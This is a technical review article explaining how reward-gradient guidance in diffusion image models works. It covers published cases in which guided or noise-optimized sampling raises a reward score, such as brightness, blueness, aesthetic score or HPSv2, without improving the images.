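# How reward guidance in diffusion sampling produces adversarial and off-manifold images

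## How a reward gradient enters diffusion sampling

Reward guidance steers a diffusion model while it generates an image. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. Reward guidance adds a push to each step in the direction that raises a reward, which is a function that scores the image. The reward might be a classifier's confidence that the picture shows a corgi, or a network's prediction of how much people would like it. The diffusion model's weights don't change, so the same model can be used with any reward that has a gradient.

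A well-known failure of reward guidance is that the score can rise while the image gets no better or gets worse. The reward gradient may add patterns that the reward network scores too highly, or it may move the sample away from the kinds of images the diffusion model learned to produce.

### Noising, denoising and the score

Training runs in the opposite direction to generation. It takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

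xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜε

The number aₜ sets how much of the image remains and σₜ how much noise covers it. In the commonest set-up aₜ² + σₜ² = 1, so the image fades as the noise grows. A network receives xₜ and the noise level t and learns, by least squares, to predict ε. A least-squares prediction is an average, so what the trained network returns, ε̂, approximates the average noise compatible with xₜ. Subtracting it gives the denoised estimate:

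x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂) / aₜ

This is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, weighted by how probable each one is. When xₜ is still very noisy, many different images are possible, so their average is blurry. Near the end of sampling, the average is almost the finished image.

The same network also supplies the score, ∇log pₜ(x), where pₜ is the density of noisy images at noise level t. The score points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Tweedie's formula ties it to the denoised estimate:

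E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + σₜ²∇log pₜ(xₜ)) / aₜ

Lu (2026) proves the formula in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*. The density pₜ is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on aₜx₀ for every clean image x₀. The gradient of each Gaussian at x is its density there times (aₜx₀ − x)/σₜ². Summing these gradients over the mixture and dividing by pₜ(x) gives the score, which by Bayes' rule is the average of (aₜx₀ − x)/σₜ² over clean images given x. Rearranging gives the formula. In terms of predicted noise, the score is −ε̂/σₜ.

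To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise. At each step it uses the network's prediction to compute the mean of a slightly cleaner image, then adds a little fresh noise. (A popular deterministic variant, DDIM, leaves the fresh noise out.)

Papers number the sampling steps in opposite directions. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) counts down from T at pure noise to 0 at the image. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) runs time from 0 at pure noise up to 1 at the image. Here "early" always means the noisy end of sampling and "late" the nearly finished end.

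### The reward tilt

Maximizing the reward alone would discard what the diffusion model learned, since the highest-scoring array of pixels need not look like a picture of anything. The usual target is therefore a compromise, the reward tilt:

p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λr(x)) / Z

Here p is the model's distribution over clean images, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The guidance scale λ sets the weight on the reward (other papers write it as β, s, w or 1/α). When λ = 0, the distribution is just p. When λ = 2, a reward one unit higher than another image's multiplies an image's relative probability by e², about 7.4.

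Among all distributions q, the tilted distribution also maximizes λ times the average reward minus the KL divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far q has moved from the original model. A larger λ therefore gives reward more weight relative to faithfulness to the model. An image that the model could never produce stays impossible under the tilt, but an improbable one with a very high reward can dominate if λ is large enough. Lu names reward hacking as a risk of large λ even for the ideal target, before any approximation.

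Sampling from the tilt means adding a gradient to the score, and the easiest case to see is a classifier. Let r(x) = log p(y | x), the log-probability of a label y, and let λ = 1. The tilt is then p(x)·p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x | y), the distribution of images with that label. For a noisy image the same rule reads

p(xₜ | y) = p(xₜ)·p(y | xₜ) / p(y)

Take logarithms, then gradients with respect to xₜ. The term p(y) does not depend on xₜ and drops out:

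∇log p(xₜ | y) = ∇log p(xₜ) + ∇log p(y | xₜ)

The first term on the right is the score that the diffusion model already provides. The second is the guidance.

For a general reward the argument is nearly the same. Each clean image x₀ now carries weight p(x₀)·exp(λr(x₀)), and noise spreads that weight over noisy images. Regrouping with Bayes' rule gives the tilted density at noise level t as pₜ(xₜ)·hₜ(xₜ)/Z, where

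hₜ(xₜ) = E[exp(λr(x₀)) | xₜ]

The exact guided score is therefore ∇log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇log hₜ(xₜ). Here hₜ averages over every clean image that could have produced xₜ. Estimating it well would require completing the sampling process many times from each intermediate state, so practical methods approximate it.

### Two ways to get the gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier to identify the object in labelled ImageNet photographs with noise added at the same levels used in the diffusion model. They then use the classifier's gradient at xₜ directly as an estimate of ∇log p(y | xₜ).

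With the gradient unscaled (scale 1), the classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50%, but the images did not look like those classes. Multiplying the gradient by 10 raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the images far more recognizable. On a model without built-in class labels, this change improved FID from 33.0 to 12.0. FID measures the distance between generated and real images in the features of an image-recognition network, and lower is better. The images became less varied, as recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

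Multiplying the gradient by 10 is not quite the same as applying the reward tilt with λ = 10. Lu points out that scaling the classifier's gradient by λ amounts to raising the averaged probability p(y | xₜ) to the power λ, whereas the tilt raises each probability to that power before averaging. The two agree only at λ = 1.

This approach needs a new network, trained on noisy images, for every new reward. Most published image networks were trained only on clean images and give poor guidance on noisy ones. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies an ordinary network to the denoised estimate x̂₀ instead of to xₜ. For Stable Diffusion, which removes noise in a compressed representation, the method first passes the estimate through the model's image decoder.

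The sampler updates xₜ, so the gradient must still be taken with respect to xₜ. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of the reward's gradient at x̂₀ and the Jacobian of the denoiser, the matrix that describes how x̂₀ changes with xₜ (*TILT*, 2026). Each guided step therefore requires backpropagation through both the reward network and the diffusion model, but any differentiable image scorer works without retraining.

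One guided step of this second kind looks as follows.

```
# from the noisy image x_t to the slightly cleaner x_prev
eps       = denoiser(x_t, t)                  # predicted noise
x0_hat    = (x_t - sigma_t * eps) / a_t       # denoised estimate
g         = gradient of r(x0_hat) with respect to x_t
mean, var = ordinary_update(x_t, eps, t)      # the unguided step
x_prev    = mean + λ * var * g + sqrt(var) * fresh_noise
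#                  ^ the guidance scale enters here
```

With a classifier trained on noisy images, g is the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) and the line for x0_hat is unnecessary. The factor var appears because an unguided step draws from a Gaussian and the reward is roughly linear over a short distance. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean by λ·var·g and leaves its variance unchanged. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) derive the general update this way in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*.

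Many implementations also vary λ during sampling. Bansal and colleagues add the gradient to the predicted noise instead of the mean, and for one of their rewards they set the gradient's strength to ten times σₜ. Values of λ are therefore hard to compare between papers without these details.

The exact guidance term averages exp(λr) over every clean image that could have produced xₜ, whereas the second method evaluates r once, at the average of those images. The reward of an average image generally differs from the average reward of the images, and the exponential widens the gap, so the two gradients do not match. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes that the shortcut is nonetheless standard. It is a plug-in estimate, a type of estimate that replaces the full average with one or a few guesses. Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute much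 of reward hacking to such estimates.

### The rewards in common use

A handful of rewards recur throughout the literature.

- **ImageNet classifiers** sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The reward is the log-probability of a chosen category. The classifier may be a noise-trained one or an ordinary one such as ResNet-50.
- **CLIP similarity** comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two vectors. OpenAI trained it on captioned images from the web so that matching pairs get similar vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the prompt's.
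- **The LAION aesthetic predictor** is a small network that reads CLIP's image vector and outputs one number for visual appeal. Its training data are human ratings of photographs (the AVA dataset), of AI-generated images (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions) and of logos.
- **ImageReward** scores how well a picture satisfies a prompt in people's eyes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained it on 136,892 comparisons in which annotators ranked images generated from real users' prompts. They built it on BLIP, another network with pretraining on images and captions.
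- **PickScore** and **HPSv2** are versions of CLIP with further training on human choices between images for the same prompt. PickScore's choices come from users of a public web application, HPSv2's from recruited annotators.

CLIP similarity, the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all rest on CLIP-style pretraining. ImageReward is less closely related to them because it uses BLIP, which has different weights but learned from similar material. Only the ImageNet classifiers, which learned from category labels, have a clearly different foundation. Two rewards with the same foundation may well miss the same flaws, which matters whenever one is used to check the other.

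None of these functions measures quality precisely, even on images generated without reward guidance. On held-out comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the image people preferred 65.1% of the time, against 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP similarity. Guessing would score 50%, and the ceiling is below 100% because the researchers agreed with one another on only 71.2% of comparisons.

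The aesthetic predictor also gives high scores to a narrow range of images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran it on about 330,000 artworks and found that it favoured realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached a score of 6, and the usual threshold for a high-quality image is 6.5. They also found that the scores used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The same predictor was used to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, so those models already had some of its biases before anyone used it to steer them.

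### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, deliberate change that greatly changes a neural network's output. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may confidently mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a person. The standard way to make such an example is to compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels and move the image a short way along it. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so changes far too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adversarial gradient" for the corresponding problem in guidance, where the gradient improves the score without moving the image in the intended direction.

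A guided step performs much the same computation as a gradient-based attack on a classifier, and sampling repeats it dozens or hundreds of times, with denoising in between. Researchers disagreed from the start about whether the denoising is enough to prevent adversarial results. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, were less sure. They noted that classifier guidance can be interpreted as such an attack. Because FID and similar metrics also rely on an image classifier, they asked whether guidance improved those metrics simply by being adversarial to such networks. Their own method uses no classifier. It mixes the diffusion model's scores with and without the label, and it reached a similar trade-off between quality and variety. This showed that good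 results on these metrics do not require an attack on a classifier, but it left open how often reward gradients amount to one.

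## What counts as adversarial drift, and what does not

Researchers use "reward hacking" for two different failures, and an image can show one without the other. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use the term when the reward rises but the image looks no better. They study fine-tuning, which changes the diffusion model's weights, but their definition fits guidance just as well. Dandapanthula and Boffi use the term when guided samples over-optimize the reward and lose fidelity to the distribution that the model learned.

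### Two properties and their combinations

A guided image is adversarial if it scores higher than the unguided image from the same prompt and starting noise, but a person comparing the two sees no gain in the quality the reward is meant to measure. It is off-manifold if it lies outside the region of the model's ordinary samples for that prompt. A flat blue rectangle is therefore off-manifold when the prompt asks for a portrait, but not when it asks for a blue rectangle.

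| | Within the model's ordinary range | Outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible gain** | A recognizable corgi, under a reward for corgis | A flat blue picture, under a reward for blueness |
| **No visible gain** | An ordinary-looking scene that ignores part of the prompt, under a reward for matching it | A meaningless texture with a high classifier score for "goldfinch" |

The corgi is the intended outcome, the kind that Dhariwal and Nichol reported at a gradient scale of 10.

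The blue picture comes from Dandapanthula and Boffi, whose blueness reward led the FLUX.1 image model to leave out the artist described in the prompt. The reward is simple arithmetic on the colour channels, so there is no network to exploit, and the image is as blue as its score indicates. The mistake was choosing a reward that doesn't measure whether the artist appears.

The same researchers steered FLUX.1 with ImageReward on a prompt for a split diorama of a miner above and below ground, and got a single dramatic scene with no split. Such a scene is not unusual for the model, but it doesn't match the prompt that ImageReward scores it against. The example is somewhat ambiguous, because ImageReward was also trained on people's taste and some people may prefer the dramatic scene. *NatADiff* (2025) is a clearer example because it deliberately uses a classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion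 model towards natural-looking images that classifiers mislabel. The attacks succeed more often as the guidance strength rises, which suggests that they work by the same mechanism as ordinary classifier guidance.

Shen and colleagues produced a texture without a diffusion model by starting from a random background and following the gradient of an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 classifier towards "goldfinch" for 1,000 steps. The result was not recognizable as a bird. The more the reward gradient outweighs the diffusion model's score, the closer a guided sample comes to this kind of texture.

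Real cases can be hard to classify. Dandapanthula and Boffi used a prompt for an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, and found that guidance with ImageReward gave an unnatural scene with no brush. The unguided images had similar faults, so we can't conclude from the faults alone that guidance pushed the sample off the manifold. Guided images can also be plausible individually but faulty as a set, for instance if they are all near-copies of one picture.

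Adversarial drift is the build-up of adversarial change over many guided steps, whether or not the sample ends up off-manifold. It is one kind of reward hacking. The flat blue picture is another, if the user chose blueness as a proxy for a good portrait in blue.

Only a person can judge whether an image has visibly improved, so Kim and Sim looked for a numerical sign that it hasn't. They measured how far the score falls under the worst small change to the image, which they call the reward's sharpness. While they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, both used as proxies for human preference. This fits the idea that hacked scores depend on fragile details, although a good image can also have a fragile score. The measurements also come from successive stages of training, so sharpness and preference may both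 have changed with training time for separate reasons.

### "Adversarial" or "misaligned"

Shen and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 classifier to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". In one failed run, the final image contained no indigo bird, yet the classifier's loss was about as low as on real photographs of the species. In their preprint, they attribute such failures to "adversarial gradients". The abstract of the NeurIPS version, published later in 2024, uses "misaligned gradients" instead.

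Guidance fits the strict sense of "adversarial" poorly because there is no attacker, and nothing keeps the total change small when the sampler builds the whole image from noise. "Misaligned" implies neither an attacker nor a small change. It means only that the gradient lowers the loss in a direction other than the intended one, so it also covers plainly visible changes such as the miner's drama.

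The published version keeps the bird and most of the theory. It still introduces the problem as the adversarial gradient of the guidance network, so the new word does not mean that a finding was retracted. The wording matters for choosing a remedy. The theory concerns how sharply a network's output can change under a small perturbation, and a smoother network would reduce that problem. It would not help against a reward that smoothly and reliably gives dramatic pictures higher scores. Here "adversarial gradient" has the narrow sense of a gradient that changes the score a great deal through changes with no corresponding visible meaning.

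### Is classifier guidance an attack on a classifier?

The doubt that Ho and Salimans raised in 2022 about classifier guidance rests on an argument in four steps.

1. Classifier guidance and a gradient-based attack both move an image along the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for a chosen label.
2. One can therefore read guided sampling as an attempt to confuse the classifier.
3. FID depends on an image classifier, and so does another common metric, the Inception score. It is high when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes.
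4. Guidance may therefore improve these metrics simply because it is adversarial to classifiers, with no improvement in the pictures.

They also worried about a resemblance to GANs, an older type of image generator that learns by trying to fool a classifier. GANs already did well on these metrics, and following a classifier's gradient somewhat resembles training a GAN.

Ho and Salimans posed the conclusion as a question, and the argument doesn't support a stronger claim. Step 1 shows a similarity only in method. An attack starts from a picture with known content and succeeds when the classifier mislabels it. Guided sampling starts from noise, and if it produces a good picture of a malamute, the classifier is right to label it a malamute. Step 4 also relies on an unstated premise that a change that fools the network guiding the sampling will fool the separate network used for the metrics.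 Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, but not always.

Their answer was classifier-free guidance. A single diffusion network learns to predict noise both with the label y and, on a random fraction of training examples, without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w)ε̂(xₜ, y) − wε̂(xₜ)

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps, raising the guidance strength w from 0 to 0.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and the Inception score from 82 to 158. At w = 4 the Inception score reached 421, but FID worsened to 21.5.

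Gains of this size evidently don't require a classifier's gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol's earlier gains may still have been adversarial, because two methods can raise the same metric for different reasons.

Classifier-free guidance uses no separately trained classifier, so the sampler has no such network's errors to exploit. Ho and Salimans went further and wrote that their steps "do not resemble classifier gradients at all", because the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function. That is too strong. By the same use of Bayes' rule that justifies classifier guidance, the extra term would, with exact scores, be the gradient of the classifier that the diffusion model itself implies, and a well-trained network should come close to it. Ho and Salimans' strongly guided images still had saturated colours, so samples can leave the ordinary range without a reward network.

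In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) steered a text-to-image model with either classifier-free guidance or the gradient of a CLIP network they had trained on noisy images. For a given FID, CLIP guidance achieved higher CLIP similarity. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model, so they asked people to compare the images. People preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and similarity to the caption.

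The caption result is more informative because CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches its caption. It is good evidence that gradients from one CLIP network can inflate another's score. It applies less to Dhariwal and Nichol, whose steering classifier and evaluation network had less in common than two versions of CLIP.

### The argument from zero probability

A separate argument concerns images that leave the manifold. It starts from a fact that Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, state in passing: every reward tilt gives zero probability to any set of images that has zero probability under the base distribution. For a set A, the tilted probability is

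P_λ(A) = (1/Z) ∫_A p(x)·exp(λr(x)) dx

If p is zero throughout A, the integral is zero no matter how large λ is or how bad the reward is. A sampler that reproduced the tilt exactly would therefore never leave the support (roughly, the set of images with nonzero probability). If a guided sample does leave it, at least part of the cause must be an approximation in the guidance, steps that are too coarse, or errors in the diffusion model.

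*On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy, 2026) narrowed the possible causes of off-manifold samples under guidance towards a label. It proved that samples end on the support of the chosen class at every guidance strength γ ≥ 1, even though label guidance departs from the exact tilt when γ is above 1. The proof assumes exact scores, fine enough steps, and classes that occupy separate, bounded, convex regions.

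In the proof, each class pulls the sample towards the average of its clean images that fit the current noisy image. Guidance strengthens the chosen class's pull and makes the other classes push the sample away. Near the end of sampling, the chosen class's pull outweighs these pushes, and the sample's distance to that class's region shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/σₜ². On this account, implausible images under strong guidance come from score errors or coarse steps, and a larger γ may require finer steps.

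The theorem does not rule out adversarial drift in reward guidance, because it assumes exact label probabilities, while reward guidance uses an imperfect network. It also assumes a convex set, and photographs do not form one, since the average of two photographs is a double exposure. However, samples still reached their target in two-dimensional experiments with non-convex shapes.

A very small score error can break the guarantee. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) placed two classes on separate intervals of a line. Every point in an interval certainly belongs to its class, so the exact tilt is the same at every guidance strength. Guidance still crowds the samples towards the far end of the chosen interval. A sample overshoots that end, enters a region that noisy training data hardly ever reach, and then returns. An error in that region adds almost nothing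 to the training loss, but it can keep the sample from returning.

For any nonzero average error ε, there is a case in which sampling with strong enough guidance almost always ends outside the support. The guidance strength needed grows roughly as √(log log(1/ε)), so cutting the error from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it by only about a third. This is a worst case in which the error is placed where it does the most harm, and a trained network might not err there.

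A diffusion model that produces flawless images without guidance may still produce distorted ones with it, because some score errors have no effect until guidance begins. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, split the score error into two parts. One part changes the density of the samples as sampling proceeds. The other part, v, satisfies ∇·(pₜv) = 0, so it circulates probability without changing the density pₜ. Guidance replaces pₜ with a different density ρₜ, for which ∇·(ρₜv) is generally not zero, so v starts to distort the samples. For a class of Gaussian mixtures, they proved that v eventually causes most of the damage as guidance grows stronger. They studied classifier-free guidance, but the mechanism needs only a change of density, so it should affect reward guidance too.

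In real image models, however, a tilt can strongly favour images that are very rare but still possible, so the zero-probability argument is weaker than it seems. Suppose that one in a billion samples from the untilted model is a strange image whose reward is 15 points above that of all other images. At λ = 1, such images make up about 0.3% of the tilted distribution. At λ = 2, they make up 99.99% of it, so the user would see almost nothing else even if every approximation were perfect.

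Trained models also have no sharp support. Gaussian noise can in principle carry a sample almost anywhere, so the model gives a tiny probability to nearly every array of pixels, including those that must have zero probability for the argument to hold. In practice, "off-manifold" means a region of very low probability, and an exact tilt can make samples from that region likely if their reward is high enough.

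The argument also does not rule out adversarial images that look ordinary. These images lie well inside the support, and the exact tilt multiplies their probability by exp(λr), just as it does for images whose reward is accurate. A perfect sampler would match the tilt, which is the benchmark Dandapanthula and Boffi use, but with a flawed reward it would still hack the reward in Kim and Sim's sense.

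## Cases in which the score rose and the image did not improve

In each case below, a procedure used the gradient of a reward, and that reward rose or reached the scores that good images get, but the picture lost or never gained what the user wanted. Some cases come from reward guidance, and others come from related procedures that use the same gradient to change something else, such as the starting noise. Most are individual pictures that researchers judged by eye, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

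### A classifier and CLIP as target rewards

In the indigo-bird experiment from 2024, the classifier steered an ImageNet diffusion model through the denoised estimate. Shen and colleagues recorded the classifier's loss at every step of a failed run and a successful one. The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class. In both runs it fluctuated during the early steps and then dropped quickly, so someone watching only the loss would have accepted the failed run's image, even though it contained no bird.

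The researchers blamed an adversarial gradient, but a low loss on an image without the bird doesn't establish that cause. The classifier may have responded to a real feature, such as a background common in photographs of the species. The goldfinch texture is better evidence, since it arose without a diffusion model.

Shen and colleagues also used CLIP to guide an ImageNet model towards text prompts, comparing their method with four earlier ones. Bansal and colleagues' universal guidance and FreeDoM occasionally produced misshapen objects. Shen and colleagues think adversarial gradients probably caused this. The other two methods, LGD-MC and MPGD, tended to leave out parts of the prompt.

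The researchers steered sampling with one version of CLIP and evaluated the images with a larger one, so that adversarial images would not score well. On the larger version, the two methods that produced misshapen objects scored 25.7 and 25.9, while the two that left objects out scored 24.3 and 25.1. That ranking may be fair, since a misshapen dog matches a prompt for a dog better than no dog does, but it means that a good CLIP score does not guarantee a well-formed object.

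Shen and colleagues' method averages the gradient over randomly shifted, resized and recoloured copies of the image. It scored 27.7, and they report that it dealt with the misshapen objects. This fits their explanation, because averaging should cancel details that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. However, the method also changed the size of the guidance steps, and diffusion models of this kind produce some misshapen objects even without guidance.

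### FLUX.1 under four kinds of reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi found more varied failures in FLUX.1-dev, a much newer text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They applied guidance at only five of the 28 sampling steps, starting near the noisy end, and rescaled every gradient to the same length. They generated the images to test whether their theory, which concerns Gaussian distributions, carries over to a real model.

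One reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture, minus the average brightness outside it. Guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder the picture was meant to show. The researchers then varied the guidance scale during sampling, following a schedule from their theory, and got a high-reward image that still contained the welder.

The blueness reward, which had already removed the artist and candles from one picture, had a similar effect on a picture of a fox in a sweater. The whole image turned blue and the fox's orange fur washed out. With the schedule, the sweater and background turned blue while the fur stayed orange. The brightness reward, like the blueness reward, is simple arithmetic with no network to exploit.

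ImageReward is a learned reward, and its failures are harder to interpret, as with the miner's missing split scene. In another test, the diffusion model generated an Indian market from a prompt for dull, washed-out colours, while ImageReward scored the image against a prompt for a vibrant market. Guidance brightened the lamps but left the rest of the scene washed out. This is a partial success at best, although the two prompts deliberately conflicted.

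The fourth reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model. The prompt described a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the model was asked whether the image clearly showed a neon sign with "ECLIPSE" as its main readable text. The reward was the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Over 20 images per condition, the average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.781 without guidance to 0.626 with it. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the result as reward hacking, but it isn't reward hacking in the sense used here, because guidance failed to raise the score.

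These examples are selected images, so they don't measure how often the score rises without the image improving. For the brightness, blueness and ImageReward tests, the researchers made four images per condition and judged them by eye. They had also tried other prompts and settings. Of the 50 to 55 GPU-hours they used on FLUX.1, only about 10 went into the published figures and tables.

### Optimizing the noise instead of the steps

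A related procedure leaves every denoising step as it is and uses the reward gradient to change the noise that goes in. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, treat the whole sampling process as one function M, which turns noise z into a finished image. They improve z by repeated gradient steps of size η:

z ← z + η∇r(M(z))

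The gradient is taken with respect to z, which contains the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each step. Every update runs the full sampler and backpropagates through every step, so one image takes minutes instead of seconds.

Unlike reward guidance, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) computes the reward on the finished image rather than on a denoised estimate, so errors from using that estimate can't be the cause of its failures. DNO also has no reward-tilted distribution as its target. In its basic form, it keeps optimizing the reward until someone stops it, which makes over-optimization more likely.

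Tang and colleagues focused on reward hacking that takes images outside the range of the original model. They first showed this with a toy model that generates points on a ring. The reward was highest at a point well outside the ring, and after 1,000 gradient steps every sample had left the ring.

One experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and a reward for average brightness. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white. The image looked ordinary but did not match the prompt. The researchers chose a reward that contradicted the prompt because this makes the failure easy to trigger and check.

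One study traced this failure to the noise vector z. Optimization can push z towards values that random sampling would almost never produce, such as all zeros, and the network was not trained on such inputs. The study added a penalty for noise that no longer looks statistically random, and tested it with 1,000 random seeds on prompts for black animals with a reward for brightness, and for white animals with a reward for darkness. The penalty slowed the optimization slightly but kept the images closer to their prompts, as measured by CLIP and a second image-text matching model.

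Learned rewards caused less drift. When Tang and colleagues optimized the LAION aesthetic score without the penalty, HPSv2 and PickScore fell, which suggests that the higher aesthetic score did not reflect better images. With the penalty, neither score fell.

### The fly that wasn't there

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports clear failures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 even when DNO was run with the penalty. Given a prompt for an image of a fly and the aesthetic predictor as reward, DNO produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so its score does not measure whether the image matches the prompt.

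Other rewards gave more extreme results:

- Under a darkness reward, DNO produced almost completely black images, and a white cat in the prompt disappeared.
- Under a brightness reward, a prompt for a black animal led to an overly white, unrealistic picture.
- With small JPEG file size as the reward, prompts for a blue pig and a yellow rabbit ended in nearly blank images. File size has no usable gradient, so an estimate has to take its place.
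- Under the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, the pictures drifted towards oversaturated colours and lost detail.

Zhai and colleagues argue that the penalty on the noise fails because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image, so keeping the noise normal doesn't guarantee a normal image. Their method, MIRA, instead penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved from the one the original noise would have given.

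This study includes averages, unlike the FLUX.1 examples. Over 45 prompts for single animals, DNO raised the mean aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, while MIRA reached 5.65. MIRA scored higher on CLIPScore, a rescaled CLIP similarity between image and prompt, with 25.96 to DNO's 22.96.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also compared images that DNO had optimized for aesthetic score with images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. It preferred DNO's on only 19 of 45 prompts (42%), though a judge with no preference would choose them 19 times or fewer about one time in five. This result makes it hard to believe that DNO made the images much better when it raised their aesthetic score by 3.7 points, but it doesn't establish that DNO made them worse.

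However, GPT-4o was not a neutral judge. Its prompt said to avoid images with overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening or an all-black or all-white frame, the faults Zhai and colleagues had seen in DNO. The prompt also named the target reward and said to take it into account. This may explain why GPT-4o preferred DNO to the unmodified model 67% of the time under the darkness reward and 76% under the brightness reward, despite the blacked-out and whited-out examples.

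The human study avoids both problems. One hundred anonymous volunteers saw pairs of images in random order and chose the one they would rather receive for the prompt, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against appearance. "Neither" or "both" counted as half a win for each side. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, MIRA had a win rate of 80.3% against DNO, even though MIRA's images had much lower aesthetic scores.

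The volunteers did not compare DNO with the unmodified model, which would have directly tested whether optimization helped. MIRA is a reasonable stand-in for the unmodified model because its mean aesthetic score is only 0.28 higher and its images are similar. By CMMD, a measure of distance between sets of images, MIRA's images were 0.063 from the unmodified model's, compared with 0.281 for DNO's.

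The preference for MIRA was much weaker in a second study, where it won only 55.8% against DNO using SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with HPSv2 as the reward. Unlike the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so dropping the subject should raise the score less. The change of model may also have narrowed the gap. In a third study, on a fast version of SDXL, MIRA won 63.4% against ReNO, another method that optimizes noise.

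### Rewriting the predictions

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the noise predictions themselves, along with the starting noise. The procedure runs the diffusion model once to get initial predictions ε̂, then changes them by following the reward gradient. The gradient passes through the arithmetic of the sampler but not through the diffusion network, so each update takes much less computation, but the changed predictions may be ones the network would never output.

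After each gradient step, a stabilizer repeats the sampling steps and mixes the optimized predictions with fresh ones from the network. The network's share is largest in the early steps and falls to zero in the later half. Removing the stabilizer produces a fairly clear case of reward hacking. The table compares the versions on 400 prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the target reward. FID comes from a separate comparison with real photographs.

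| | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | CLIPScore | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 0.015 | 135.4 |
| Without stabilizer | 44.49 | 23.42 | 26.98 | −0.038 | 235.6 |
| With stabilizer | 40.75 | 23.41 | 30.51 | 0.702 | 130.9 |

Without the stabilizer, the target reward nearly doubled, but CLIPScore and ImageReward fell and FID became much worse. The published example, a spoon with eyes and a smile, was visibly noisy.

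Without the stabilizer, PickScore rose almost exactly as much as it did with it, so it did not reveal the problem. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, so they may share a weakness here. The fall in CLIPScore would not be enough by itself to show that the images got worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested ReNeg, which uses a reward to learn a description of what an image should avoid. It lowered CLIPScore slightly more, to 26.64, but human raters scored its images higher on average than the unmodified model's. The noisy picture and the jump in FID are stronger evidence.

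With the stabilizer on, the target reward rose sharply and the images also improved. Every held-out reward in the table rose. Two annotators rated 50 images per method from 1 to 5 for quality and faithfulness to the prompt, and the average rose from 3.00 for the unmodified model to 3.60 with the stabilizer. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average rose from 4.04 to 4.26. DNO also improved the images, averaging 3.33 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

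This last figure seems to conflict with GPT-4o's unfavorable assessment of DNO in Zhai and colleagues' tests. But Zhang and colleagues used HPSv2 as the reward, whereas GPT-4o's 42% was for images optimized for the aesthetic predictor. The two results are compatible if optimizing a reward that depends on the prompt is safer than optimizing one that doesn't. With two annotators and 50 images, there are too few ratings to establish whether it is.

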